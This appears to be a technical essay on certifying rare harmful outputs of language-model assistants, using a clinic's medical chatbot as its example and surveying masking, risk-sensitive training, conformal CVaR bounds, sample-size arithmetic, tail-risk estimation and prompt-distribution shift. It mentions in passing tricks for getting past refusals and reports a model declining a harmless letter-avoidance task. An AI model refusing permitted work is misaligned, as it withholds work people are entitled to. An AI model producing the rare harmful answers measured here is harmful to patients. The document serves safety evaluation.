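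P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential function is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, and so does every possible answer. Training changes the scores but not the formula. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, conclude that fine-tuning alone can never completely remove an answer. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu and colleagues derive the model that would be optimal under the combined score r − λC and the usual KL penalty:

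π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β)

Any harmful answer that the starting model could give therefore stays possible, however large λ is.

This rules out a promise that harmful answers will never occur, but they may still be extremely rare. If a rare harmful answer has a combined score 10 points below all the others and β is 1, its probability falls by a factor of about 22,000. With β at 0.1, it falls by a factor of e^100, and no patient would ever see it. Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens. Chen and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. This makes many answers impossible, but it removes them because they are unlikely, not because they are harmful, so a wrong dose to which the model assigns a high probability can still appear.

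A hard filter can reduce a probability to exactly zero. The system can remove a forbidden token from the list of possible next tokens at every step, which is called masking, or check each finished draft and reject those that fail. An instruction in the prompt does not guarantee this. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a test in which models had to write without a certain letter. Claude 4.7 Opus used the letter in the requested text 72 times, and GPT-5.5 did so 8 times. In another 50 cases, GPT-5.5 declined the task and used the letter while explaining why. Masking every token that contains the letter would have prevented all of these failures.

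Masking, though, can change the proportions among the acceptable answers. Suppose an assistant begins half its answers with "Take" and half with "Phone us". After "Take", it names a banned drug 90% of the time and some other drug 10% of the time. With the banned name masked, the assistant recommends the other drug in 50% of its answers, because it must still name a drug after writing "Take". Rejecting whole drafts that name the banned drug keeps the original proportions, so about 9% of the remaining answers recommend the other drug and 91% tell the patient to phone. Kim and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science (P ≠ NP), no efficient model that writes token by token can reproduce those proportions in every case.

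*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) explains that rejection sampling takes an average of 1/G drafts per answer, where G is the chance that a draft passes. This number is large when few drafts pass, but the clinic wants to exclude something rare. If 99% of drafts pass, the system needs about 1.01 drafts per answer. It would have to abstain only on questions where nearly every draft fails.

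The guarantee of zero harmful answers covers only the harms that the check rejects. That is enough when the check is a list of other patients' names, but checking for harm in general requires a judge that can make mistakes. If 1% of drafts are harmful and the judge misses a fifth of them, about 0.2% of the answers patients see are still harmful, which is twice her limit of 0.1%.

### Training for the tail

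*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, by Chittepu and colleagues, replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), starts from an ideal called *first-order stochastic dominance*. When each model's answers are sorted from lowest to highest cost, the new model dominates if its cost is no higher than the starting model's at every position. Its average cost, VaR and CVaR then can't be higher either.

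RAD enforces a looser condition:

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ, with q running from 0 to 1

The developer chooses the weights w. Equal weights correspond to the average, and weights on the top end alone correspond to CVaR. The condition adds up the improvements and ignores any deterioration. With equal weights and κ = 10, as in the experiments, a model could satisfy the condition by lowering the cost of 99% of its answers by 11 points, for a total of 10.89, even if it raised the cost of the worst 1% by 100 points. Chittepu and colleagues state that the promised improvement in CVaR follows only if the deteriorations vanish, which they say typically happens as training converges. RAD is a training objective and has no safety test with a chosen failure probability, so it gives no statistical guarantee.

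The experiments covered seven versions, each trained three times on Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model used in training rated 97% of the CVaR version's answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The version with equal weights reached 92% and the one aimed at VaR reached 88%, so the choice of weights matters a good deal. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had a lower CVaR but a higher average cost, and a reward model rated its answers as less helpful. This trade-off is sensible for a clinic, but 3% of the CVaR version's answers still scored as unsafe, which is 30 times the owner's limit.

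The researchers also compared the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%. The results varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs, so this difference may be due to chance. A version whose weights rise exponentially towards the most harmful answers did better. It was rated less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28% of prompts and more harmful on 20%.

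Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, constrain each training example separately. Their method gives each example its own weight, whereas Safe RLHF uses a single weight λ. An example's weight rises as long as the example breaks its limit, so training concentrates on the hard cases. Because some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, a relaxed version can loosen individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the amount.

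For safety, the method requires refusal to be likely enough on every unsafe prompt and unlikely enough on every safe one. Hounie and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Its average loss on the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09 with separate constraints and 0.31 with a constraint on the average. With separate constraints, it refused all the unsafe test prompts and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%, compared with 9% for methods that constrained the average and had the same refusal rate.

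A cost model from the Safe RLHF project rated 96% of the answers to another set of prompts harmless, which is a useful check on the 100% figure. A refusal rate is also a poor measure of the harm the clinic is most likely to do, since a patient who gets the wrong dose has usually asked an acceptable question.

Hounie and colleagues found that tightening the limit on the average hardly shrank the large violations, which bears directly on HC-RLHF's wide safety margin. Training further improved results on the easy examples but not on the hard ones. They showed this on a model that ranks search results, so it may not carry over fully to chat, but we would expect the same behaviour wherever good scores can offset bad ones.

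The constraints apply to the training examples, so a patient's new question has no weight of its own. Hounie and colleagues leave bounds for new data to later work, so their method is also a training objective without a statistical guarantee, although the improvements carried over to their test sets.

### Certifying the tail

Chen and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee. Their method leaves the model unchanged and sets a threshold λ on a machine-generated harm score, like the confidence threshold in conformal risk control. To calibrate λ, the owner collects n prompts, has the model write several answers to each, and asks people to rate them all. For any λ, the loss on a prompt is the worst human rating among the answers whose machine score is below λ. If no answer scores below λ, the system declines and the loss is zero. Raising λ can only add answers, so the loss never falls as λ rises.

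The method then computes an upper bound on CVaR for each λ:

estimated CVaR + z · σ̂ / √n

Here σ̂ measures how much the estimate varies, and z plays the same part as the factor t in the safety test. Going up from the lowest threshold, the method takes the last λ before the bound exceeds the limit α. The result is

Pr(CVaR ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

This guarantee has the Seldonian form, with conditional value at risk (CVaR) in place of the average. It holds even if the machine's scores match the human ratings poorly, because the human ratings determine the threshold. Poor scores only make the system reject more drafts. The system may show the patient any answer below the threshold, because the loss counts the worst acceptable answer.

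Chen and colleagues suggest that a deployed system generate drafts until one falls below the threshold. But the system should decline to answer after generating as many drafts per prompt as in calibration, because calibration counted a prompt with no acceptable draft as harmless, and a system that keeps generating drafts will eventually answer such a prompt.

The bound relies on the normal approximation, so strictly the guarantee holds only as n goes to infinity. Two more cautious versions hold for any n. The simpler one uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which makes it hard to certify a far tail. With 6,000 prompts and δ = 5%, it uses the highest possible loss for the worst 1.8% of prompts. The bound is therefore uninformative for the worst 1 in 1,000, where it equals the highest possible loss.

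In their experiments, Chen and colleagues calibrated on 6,000 prompts known to provoke toxic language and tested on another 4,000, with answers from Llama 2 7B. They limited the average toxicity of the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of answers. All three versions of the method met their limits, and the one with the normal approximation rejected the fewest drafts. However, a toxicity classifier called Detoxify replaced human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it supplied the machine scores. The experiments are good evidence that the calibration works, but they used a much milder tail than the clinic's and included no real human disagreement.

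Two later papers extend the idea. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) generalises conformal risk control from expected loss to CVaR, with a guarantee that holds on average over calibrations. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the system as new data arrive, with a guarantee that holds even if the data keep changing. It also explains that tail control is generally difficult because people observe the events that determine CVaR least often.

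### Harm per answer and harm in total

Even a very low rate of harmful answers can cause a lot of harm when an assistant is widely used. At one harmful answer in a million, an assistant that gives a billion answers a day gives about 1,000 harmful ones daily. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI has since reported more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The clinic's limit of 1 in 1,000 would allow 2.5 million harmful answers a day if an assistant gave 2.5 billion.

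For harms so severe that even one is too many, the total that matters is the chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. If the n questions have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to each question, the chance of at least one harmful answer reaches 63% after a million questions. A developer who wants to keep that chance at 1% over a billion questions needs a rate of about 1 harmful answer in 100 billion.

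A per-answer limit still makes sense for the clinic. The assistant's benefits also grow with the number of answers, and patients who can't ask it may search the web or wait too long before phoning. The owner can compare its rate of harmful answers with her receptionists' rate of bad advice. But the clinic can easily lower the harm rate without reducing the number of injured patients, by adding thousands of questions about opening hours or splitting each long answer into two short messages. A patient also cares about her total risk. If she asks 500 questions a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives her a 39% chance of at least one harmful answer that year.

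A regulator has more reason to limit the total, because the public bears all of it. A provider allowed ten severe injuries a year has to halve its injury rate every time its traffic doubles, so a rate certified at launch becomes too lenient as traffic grows. The clinic's owner could limit both the rate and the total by keeping 1 in 1,000 for harm of any kind and setting a much lower rate for severe injuries, based on the number she could accept in a year.

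Even a limit on the expected total can mislead us if we treat harmful answers as independent accidents. Copies of one model make the same mistake whenever patients ask the same question, whereas a thousand doctors make different mistakes on different days. If two clinics use the same model, a patient who checks one clinic's assistant against the other's gets no real second opinion.

If any two answers have a correlation of ρ in whether they are harmful, the number of harmful answers among n has a variance of

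n · h · (1 − h) · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

If a model gives a billion answers a day and the rate h is one in a million, it gives an average of 1,000 harmful answers a day. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so the number changes little from day to day. A pairwise correlation of one in a million between failures raises the standard deviation to about 1,000. In a more extreme case, the model could give no harmful answers on 99 days and 100,000 on the hundredth, perhaps because of a faulty update or a widely shared trick for getting past its refusals. The average would be the same, but if each harmful answer sent one person to hospital, hospitals could cope with 1,000 extra patients a day far more easily than with 100,000 at once.

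When mistakes are correlated, the provider can at least correct all the copies at once after finding the fault. But none of the limits in this section would restrict bad days. VaR and CVaR, as defined here, rank individual answers, so their values are the same whether the harmful answers are spread out over time or come all together. To limit bad days, the owner or a regulator would have to measure harm per day and limit the tail of that distribution. They could not do this before release, because there would be no daily use to measure.

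## How many tests a rare harm requires

The clinic's owner has two limits to check before release. She accepts at most 1 harmful answer of any kind in 1,000, and for severe injuries she might accept 1 in a million. Checking either limit means asking the assistant test questions and counting the harmful answers. The second limit needs about a thousand times as many tests as the first, and testing alone becomes impractical for limits much stricter than the second.

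### Counting from zero

Suppose the test finds no harmful answers at all. If the true harm rate is h, and the tester draws n questions independently and takes one answer to each, the chance of this happening is (1 − h)ⁿ. An assistant exactly at the harm limit α should have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, so

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, n is 2,995. With α at 1 in a million, it is about 3 million. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, n is always roughly 3/α, which statisticians call the rule of three. The betting test described for HC-RLHF needed about 6,000 harmless answers for α = 0.001, roughly 3,000 more, because it allows the result to be checked after every answer.

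A doctor who reads one answer a minute would finish 2,995 answers in about 50 hours. Three million would take her 25 working years.

The tests have to be independent, so 100 answers to each of 30 questions don't count as 3,000 tests. If the assistant always gives a harmful answer to 1 question in 1,000 and never to the others, a set of 30 questions has a 97% chance of containing none of those questions, however many answers the tester collects.

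Hoeffding's inequality, which the strict algorithms of 2019 relied on, requires far more data. Its margin is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), and with no harmful answers the upper bound equals the margin. To bring that down to α, the tester needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2α²)

or about 1.5 million answers for a limit of 1 in 1,000. That is 500 times as many as the exact calculation, for the same limit and the same confidence. The inequality is so wasteful here because its margin has to be wide enough for any harm rate, including 50%, where the measured share varies most from one test to the next. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the variance is about 250 times smaller, and this form of the inequality makes no use of that. The gap also widens as limits get stricter, because n grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α. For a limit of 1 in a million, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5 trillion answers.

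The exact calculation also works when the test does find harmful answers. Clopper and Pearson published it in 1934. If k of the n answers are harmful, the upper bound is the rate h at which k or fewer would turn up with probability δ:

Σ C(n, j) · hʲ · (1 − h)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. With k = 0, this matches the first formula. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses a two-sided version, which splits δ equally between a lower and an upper bound. With that version, the owner would need 3,688 tests instead of 2,995. She needs only the upper bound, so she can put the whole 5% on it.

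A single harmful answer among the 2,995 raises the bound from 0.100% to 0.158%, and a second raises it to 0.210%, so either way she gets NSF. But she can plan a longer test that tolerates a few:

| Harmful answers allowed | Tests needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Chance that an assistant with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% |
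| 3 | 7,752 | 99% |

One in four assistants with a tenth of the permitted harm would fail the shortest test. An assistant with half the permitted harm would pass it only 22% of the time, and the owner needs around 25,000 tests to give that assistant a 90% chance of passing. She has to choose the row before testing starts, because moving down a row after a failure counts as a second attempt, and she would have to divide δ between the attempts.

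### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the kind of requirement that applied to flight control, a failure probability of about 1 in a billion over ten hours. They wrote the average time to see one failure as

T = R · K · t / P

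where R is the time one test takes, K is how often the system receives an input, t is the length of the flight and P is the acceptable chance of failure. If tests run at the speed of real use, R · K is 1, and the test has to last 1/P times as long as the flight. One copy of the software would need over a million years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten.

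The provider with a billion questions to answer needs a rate of 1 harmful answer in 100 billion. By the same arithmetic, it has to test 300 billion answers to show that rate with 95% confidence, which is 300 times as many as it plans to give.

A developer who repairs each fault as it appears and projects the improvement forward would still need impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend holds over many powers of ten where nobody has any data.

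Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued the same year that testing alone can't establish such low failure rates. A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose the owner starts with no idea of the harm rate and regards every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n harmless answers in a row, the probability that the next n are harmless too is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

which is almost exactly one half. A clean test of 3,000 answers therefore gives her even odds on the next 3,000. If she starts with good reasons to expect a low rate, the odds improve, but then most of her confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that scientific evidence supports only relatively modest claims, and Ladkin (2005) advised engineers to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they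 can't demonstrate.

Some replies to this argument work better for a chat assistant than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second per input to test, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. Many copies of a language model can also run at once. A thousand copies that each take ten seconds per answer would write 3 million answers in about eight hours. The obstacle is then judging the answers. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an output often takes longer than producing it, and for the clinic, a doctor has to do the checking.

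Another reply is to combine several systems. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input only once in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli objected that independence at such low rates is as hard to test as the failure rate itself, and that experiments with separately written programs had given reasons to doubt it. Independence is even less likely for two language models trained on much the same web pages.

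A more convincing version pairs a complicated system with a checker so simple that it may have no faults. The clinic could add a program that blocks any dose above the maximum in a printed table. If the assistant suggests such a dose in 1 answer in 1,000, and the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the chance of an excessive dose reaching a patient is about 1 in a million, provided that the program's faults are independent of the assistant's mistakes. The clinic can reach this estimate without testing 3 million answers. But the program's 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault is an expert's judgement, not a measured frequency, and the program would not catch a missed stroke.

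The owner could also rely on the record of an assistant that other clinics already use, which may include millions of answers. This evidence counts only if those clinics noticed harmful answers, their patients ask similar questions, and the developer hasn't changed the model since. Collecting it also exposed those patients to the risk that the certificate was supposed to rule out beforehand.

Despite these difficulties, the clinic can test the limit of 1 in 1,000 in two weeks. A limit of 1 in a million would take far more tests, and the clinic can't test a limit of 1 in 100 billion without making assumptions that the tests can't check.

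### Asking the same question ten thousand times

When a model usually refuses harmful requests, much of the risk comes from rare answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to bypass their refusals. They first generated one answer to each request by choosing the most probable token at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness and used a judge model to look for harmful ones.

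| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests that drew at least one answer judged harmful in 10,000 attempts, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is not the share of its answers that are harmful. A request that draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of being counted. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would also put 63% of requests in this column even if the model never gave a harmful answer, so part of the increase could come from the judge's errors.

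If the clinic's assistant chooses words at random in use, but the tester always takes the most probable ones, she is testing a different system and could miss nearly all the rare failures. She can avoid this by sampling one answer per question in the same way as in use. The count of harmful answers then estimates the overall harm rate correctly, whether the harm is spread thinly over all questions or concentrated on a few.

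### Estimating a rare rate from 500 answers

Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the alteration. If p(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, and q(y | x) is the altered version's probability, the estimate from k answers is

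ĥ(x) = (1/k) · Σ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] · L(yᵢ)

L is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If the altered version gives some harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the original, each appearance of that answer adds 1/10,000 to the sum. Conformal policy control reweights its calibration answers in the same way.

With 500 answers, this method can estimate harm rates near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 directly sampled answers would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per question and found that importance sampling reached similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested on 20 leading but otherwise harmless questions.

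These comparisons leave out questions for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so they don't test the lowest estimates. One of those is 5 in a trillion, which is too low for direct sampling to check. The method also requires the model's weights, which a clinic that rents its assistant doesn't have.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate, but a single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose the clinic's assistant gives two kinds of harmful answer to a question, a wrong dose in 0.5 of 10,000 answers and false reassurance in 1.5 of 10,000. The altered version gives a wrong dose in half of its answers but false reassurance in only 1 of 100,000, less often than the original. Each wrong dose then has a weight of 1/10,000, and each false reassurance has a weight of 15.

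In 99.5% of runs, the 500 answers contain no false reassurance, and the estimate is about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the true rate. In the other 0.5%, one such answer appears and the estimate jumps to 3%, 150 times too high. The average over all runs equals the true rate, but almost every owner who ran the method would get an estimate that was too low. They couldn't tell from the data, because in those runs all the harmful answers have the same tiny weight, so the estimate looks very precise.

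She could limit the weights by drawing half of the 500 answers from the original assistant. No weight could then exceed 2, so she could calculate a valid upper bound. But only the 250 original answers could reveal a harm that the altered version hardly ever produces, and 250 harmless answers can't rule out a rate below 1.2%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 original answers, as the rule of three requires. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of answers needed to measure the harms that the altered version makes more common, but not the number needed to prove that there are no others.

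### Searching the tree of answers

A tester who has a language model's weights can also calculate the probability of any given answer instead of sampling. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful answers to a question would give the exact harm rate for that question. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of up to 128 tokens, there are about 10⁶⁴⁰ possible answers, which is too many to check.

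*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a search of a small part of this tree, guided towards answers that are likely to be harmful. When the search reaches a harmful answer, it adds that answer's probability to a running total. The total can never exceed the true harm rate, because any harmful answers in the rest of the tree would only add to it. Assuming the judge's verdicts are correct, this lower bound is certain, with no failure probability δ.

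The search can't supply an upper bound in the same way. If it has found harmful answers with a total probability of 1 in a million, the answers it hasn't examined could all be harmless or all be harmful. To prove that the probability of harm is at most 1 in 1,000, it would have to find *harmless* answers with a total probability of at least 99.9%, but it is designed to look for harmful ones.

In one experiment with Phi-4, a search limited to 1,000 tokens showed that the harm rate was at least 2 in 100 trillion. A random sample with the same number of tokens showed that it was at most 26%, the bound that about 12 harmless answers would give. For a smaller Llama model, the bounds were 4 in 10 million and 5%. Each true rate could be anywhere between its two bounds. Both tests counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so they are better evidence for the mathematics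 than for the models' safety.

Such a tiny lower bound can refute a claim. If a provider promises that at most 1 in 10 million answers to any question will be harmful, a lower bound of 4 in 10 million on one question proves the promise false. The developer can also use the harmful answers found by the search in further training.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, search the same tree but obtain bounds on both sides. Their program keeps three running totals: the probability of answers it has found to be acceptable, the probability of those it has found to be harmful, and the probability of everything it hasn't resolved. At every moment,

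harmful ≤ h ≤ harmful + unresolved

The program always extends the most probable unfinished answer. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves every answer above a chosen probability with fewer model evaluations. This search finds harmless answers, because those are usually the most probable.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights on leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. Each task had 300 prompts, most of them written to provoke bad behaviour. For email addresses of at most 16 tokens, the bounds were tight. Qwen3-4B leaked an address with an average probability between 48.3% and 48.7%. For toxic text of up to 32 tokens, the bounds on the same model's average were much wider, at 9% and 32%. They called a prompt safe if at most 10% of the answers to it were harmful. By this standard, 142 of the 300 prompts were safe, 54 were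 risky and 104 remained undecided.

The BEAVER paper also compares its program with a reimplementation of the one-sided search, giving both the same budget on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, BEAVER showed 47 prompts to be risky for one model and 8 for another, while the one-sided search showed 20 and 6. BEAVER also showed 22 prompts to be safe for the second model, but the one-sided search could not show any prompt to be safe. Its counts of risky prompts depend on the reimplementation, but its inability to show that a prompt is safe follows from the method.

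A standard of 10% is 100 times looser than the clinic's, and tightening it takes much more computation. On the code task, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the probability below which their program ignores an answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The average gap between the bounds fell from 39 to 15 percentage points, while the number of model evaluations per prompt rose from about 220 to 6,100. If that trend continued, closing the gap to 0.1 points would take hundreds of billions of evaluations per prompt. A sample of 2,995 answers of 32 tokens takes fewer than 100,000 evaluations and supports the clinic's limit with 95% confidence.

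A model can phrase the same harmless reply in countless ways, each with a very small probability. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at 301 cases in which a reasoning model had decided to refuse a request. The program could show the final answer to be safe in only one of them, because the refusals were spread over too many wordings. A clinic's answers of 200 tokens would be even harder to show to be safe.

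A tester who knew the exact harm rate for each question she tried would still need to sample many questions. If 1 question in 1,000 always gets a harmful answer, she needs to sample 2,995 questions for a 95% chance of including one. Wadhwa and colleagues draw 300 prompts, classify each with BEAVER, and apply the Clopper-Pearson formula to the number classified as risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial email prompts were risky for every model. This lower bound counts undecided prompts as not risky, but for a certificate the clinic would have to count them as harmful.

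### Forecasting questions nobody has asked

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a trick for getting past a model's refusals that fails thousands of times in testing and then works after a million attempts in use. The binomial bound allows for this, since after 10,000 failed attempts, as many as 300 of the next million could succeed. A developer can't determine from the bound whether to expect 300 successes or none.

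Jones and colleagues try to predict this from the questions that came closest to succeeding. For each test question they measure the elicitation probability p, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier question. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of questions above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it:

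ln(1/n) = a · ψ + b

The ψ that solves this equation is the predicted score of the riskiest question among n.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the line implies that it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The riskiest of 10,000 questions should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%, although no question in the test had a probability above 1 in 10,000.

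The forecast is reliable only if the questions asked in use come from the same population as the test questions, and if the tail already follows a straight line among the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to chance, and that a small test may not reach far enough into the tail.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. For most of the work, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance,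 because sampling enough answers was impractical. Angell and colleagues propose their importance sampling estimates as a better input to the forecast.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% were off by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of 3,000 or more. Some of those errors probably concern probabilities too small to matter. But the method gives too low a figure a third of the time, which is far above a failure probability of 5%. The clinic could use it to decide that an assistant needs more work, but not to certify one.

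Angell and colleagues take a simpler route to unseen questions. If F(τ) is the share of questions with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They estimate F directly from the tested questions, without fitting a line to the tail. In their experiment, a model reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each. They used a random 30% of the results to estimate F, then predicted the risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but with 25 versions of every request, a random split puts some versions of nearly every request on both sides. The predictions were therefore tested mostly on new wordings of requests already used to estimate F.

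Small errors in F can also become large errors in the predicted risk as n grows. If F(τ) is 0.9999, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new questions exceeds τ is about 10%, but if F(τ) is 0.999, the chance is 63%. The method can't forecast harm probabilities above the highest one in the test, because the estimated F is exactly 1 there and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new questions. With the roughly 2,318 questions that Angell and colleagues used for estimation, the binomial bound would still allow about 1,300 questions per million to be worse than any in the test.

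## Which prompts the guarantee covers

All these counts assume that the test questions and the patients' later questions come from the same population. The clinic's 2,995 harmless answers support the limit of 1 in 1,000 only for the kinds of question in the test, in the same proportions. If patients ask a different mix of questions next year, the certificate may no longer hold, even if nobody has changed the assistant.

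Chittepu and colleagues write that HC-RLHF's guarantees "assume a stationary prompt distribution between training and deployment". They expect changing language and adversarial users to weaken the guarantees, a problem they leave to later work. For example, harmful requests that were rare in the data may become common, or users may reword a request so that a check no longer catches it.

A certificate should therefore specify the population of prompts it covers. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers could publish a model with a certified rate of risky prompts for each kind of harm and each prompt distribution. Anyone who adopts the model could then repeat the calculation for the prompts they expect, though the clinic's owner would still have to guess what her patients will ask.

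### When the mix of questions changes

Suppose 1% of the test prompts are hostile, meaning that someone is trying to get a harmful answer, and the assistant gives one to 5% of them. On the other 99% it gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time. The harm rate is

0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.06%

so the assistant is within the limit of 0.1%, and a large enough test will probably pass it. After release, word gets round that the assistant is easy to provoke, and hostile prompts rise to 10% of the total:

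0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.01% ≈ 0.51%

The assistant treats every prompt as it did in the test, but the harm rate is now five times the limit. A rise to 2% would have been enough to exceed the limit, since it gives a harm rate of about 0.11%.

If the owner can say how large such a change might be, she can allow for it. Let p(x) be the share of prompt x in the test population, q(x) its share in use, and h(x) the chance that the assistant answers it harmfully. If no prompt becomes more than W times as common, then

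harm in use = Σ q(x) · h(x) ≤ Σ W · p(x) · h(x) = W × harm in the test

With W = 10, the upper bound on the 0.06% in the example is 0.6%. The actual worst case is slightly lower because the shares in use must still add up to 100%. It occurs when the riskiest tenth of the test population makes up all the traffic. In the example, that tenth contains all the hostile prompts and some ordinary ones, which gives the same 0.51% as before.

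To keep harm within 0.1% after a tenfold shift, the owner has to certify 0.01% before release, which takes about 30,000 harmless answers instead of 3,000. This protection also works only for measures of harm that can't go below zero, such as yes-or-no labels. The assistant that scores −1 on 99% of its answers and +50 on the rest has an average score of −0.49. If the prompts behind the bad answers become ten times as common, the average rises to 4.1, whereas multiplying −0.49 by ten gives −4.9.

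The larger problem is that no test data can confirm W, because it describes the future. If somebody publishes a new way to get past refusals next month, prompts that use it will have had a share of zero in the test, so no finite W covers them.

The owner can get a better guarantee if she knows which groups of prompts may become more common. Suppose she tests hostile and ordinary prompts separately, with δ divided between the two tests, and shows that the harm rate is at most 6% for the first group and 0.02% for the second. Her limit then holds as long as hostile prompts make up no more than about 1.3% of all prompts. She can check that condition after release, which she can't do with a guess about W. But the mix of prompts within each group still has to stay the same.

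Seldonian researchers have studied how this kind of change affects fairness. In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) address cases where some subgroups of a population become more or less common after training, which often invalidates earlier fairness guarantees. Their *Shifty* algorithms give high-confidence guarantees that hold under such a shift, without any data from the setting where the model will be used. They tested a version based on the t-test, using records of university entrance exams and students' later success. They report that its models avoided unfair bias under demographic shift, while models from existing methods did not. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues tried to reproduce this work in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. They note that the claim that *Shifty* loses no performance depends on having enough training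 data.

That result only partly applies to the clinic. A university can usually tell which group a student belongs to, and the list of groups changes slowly. But a hostile prompt may look like an ordinary one, and its author has a reason to disguise it.

### Watching the prompts after release

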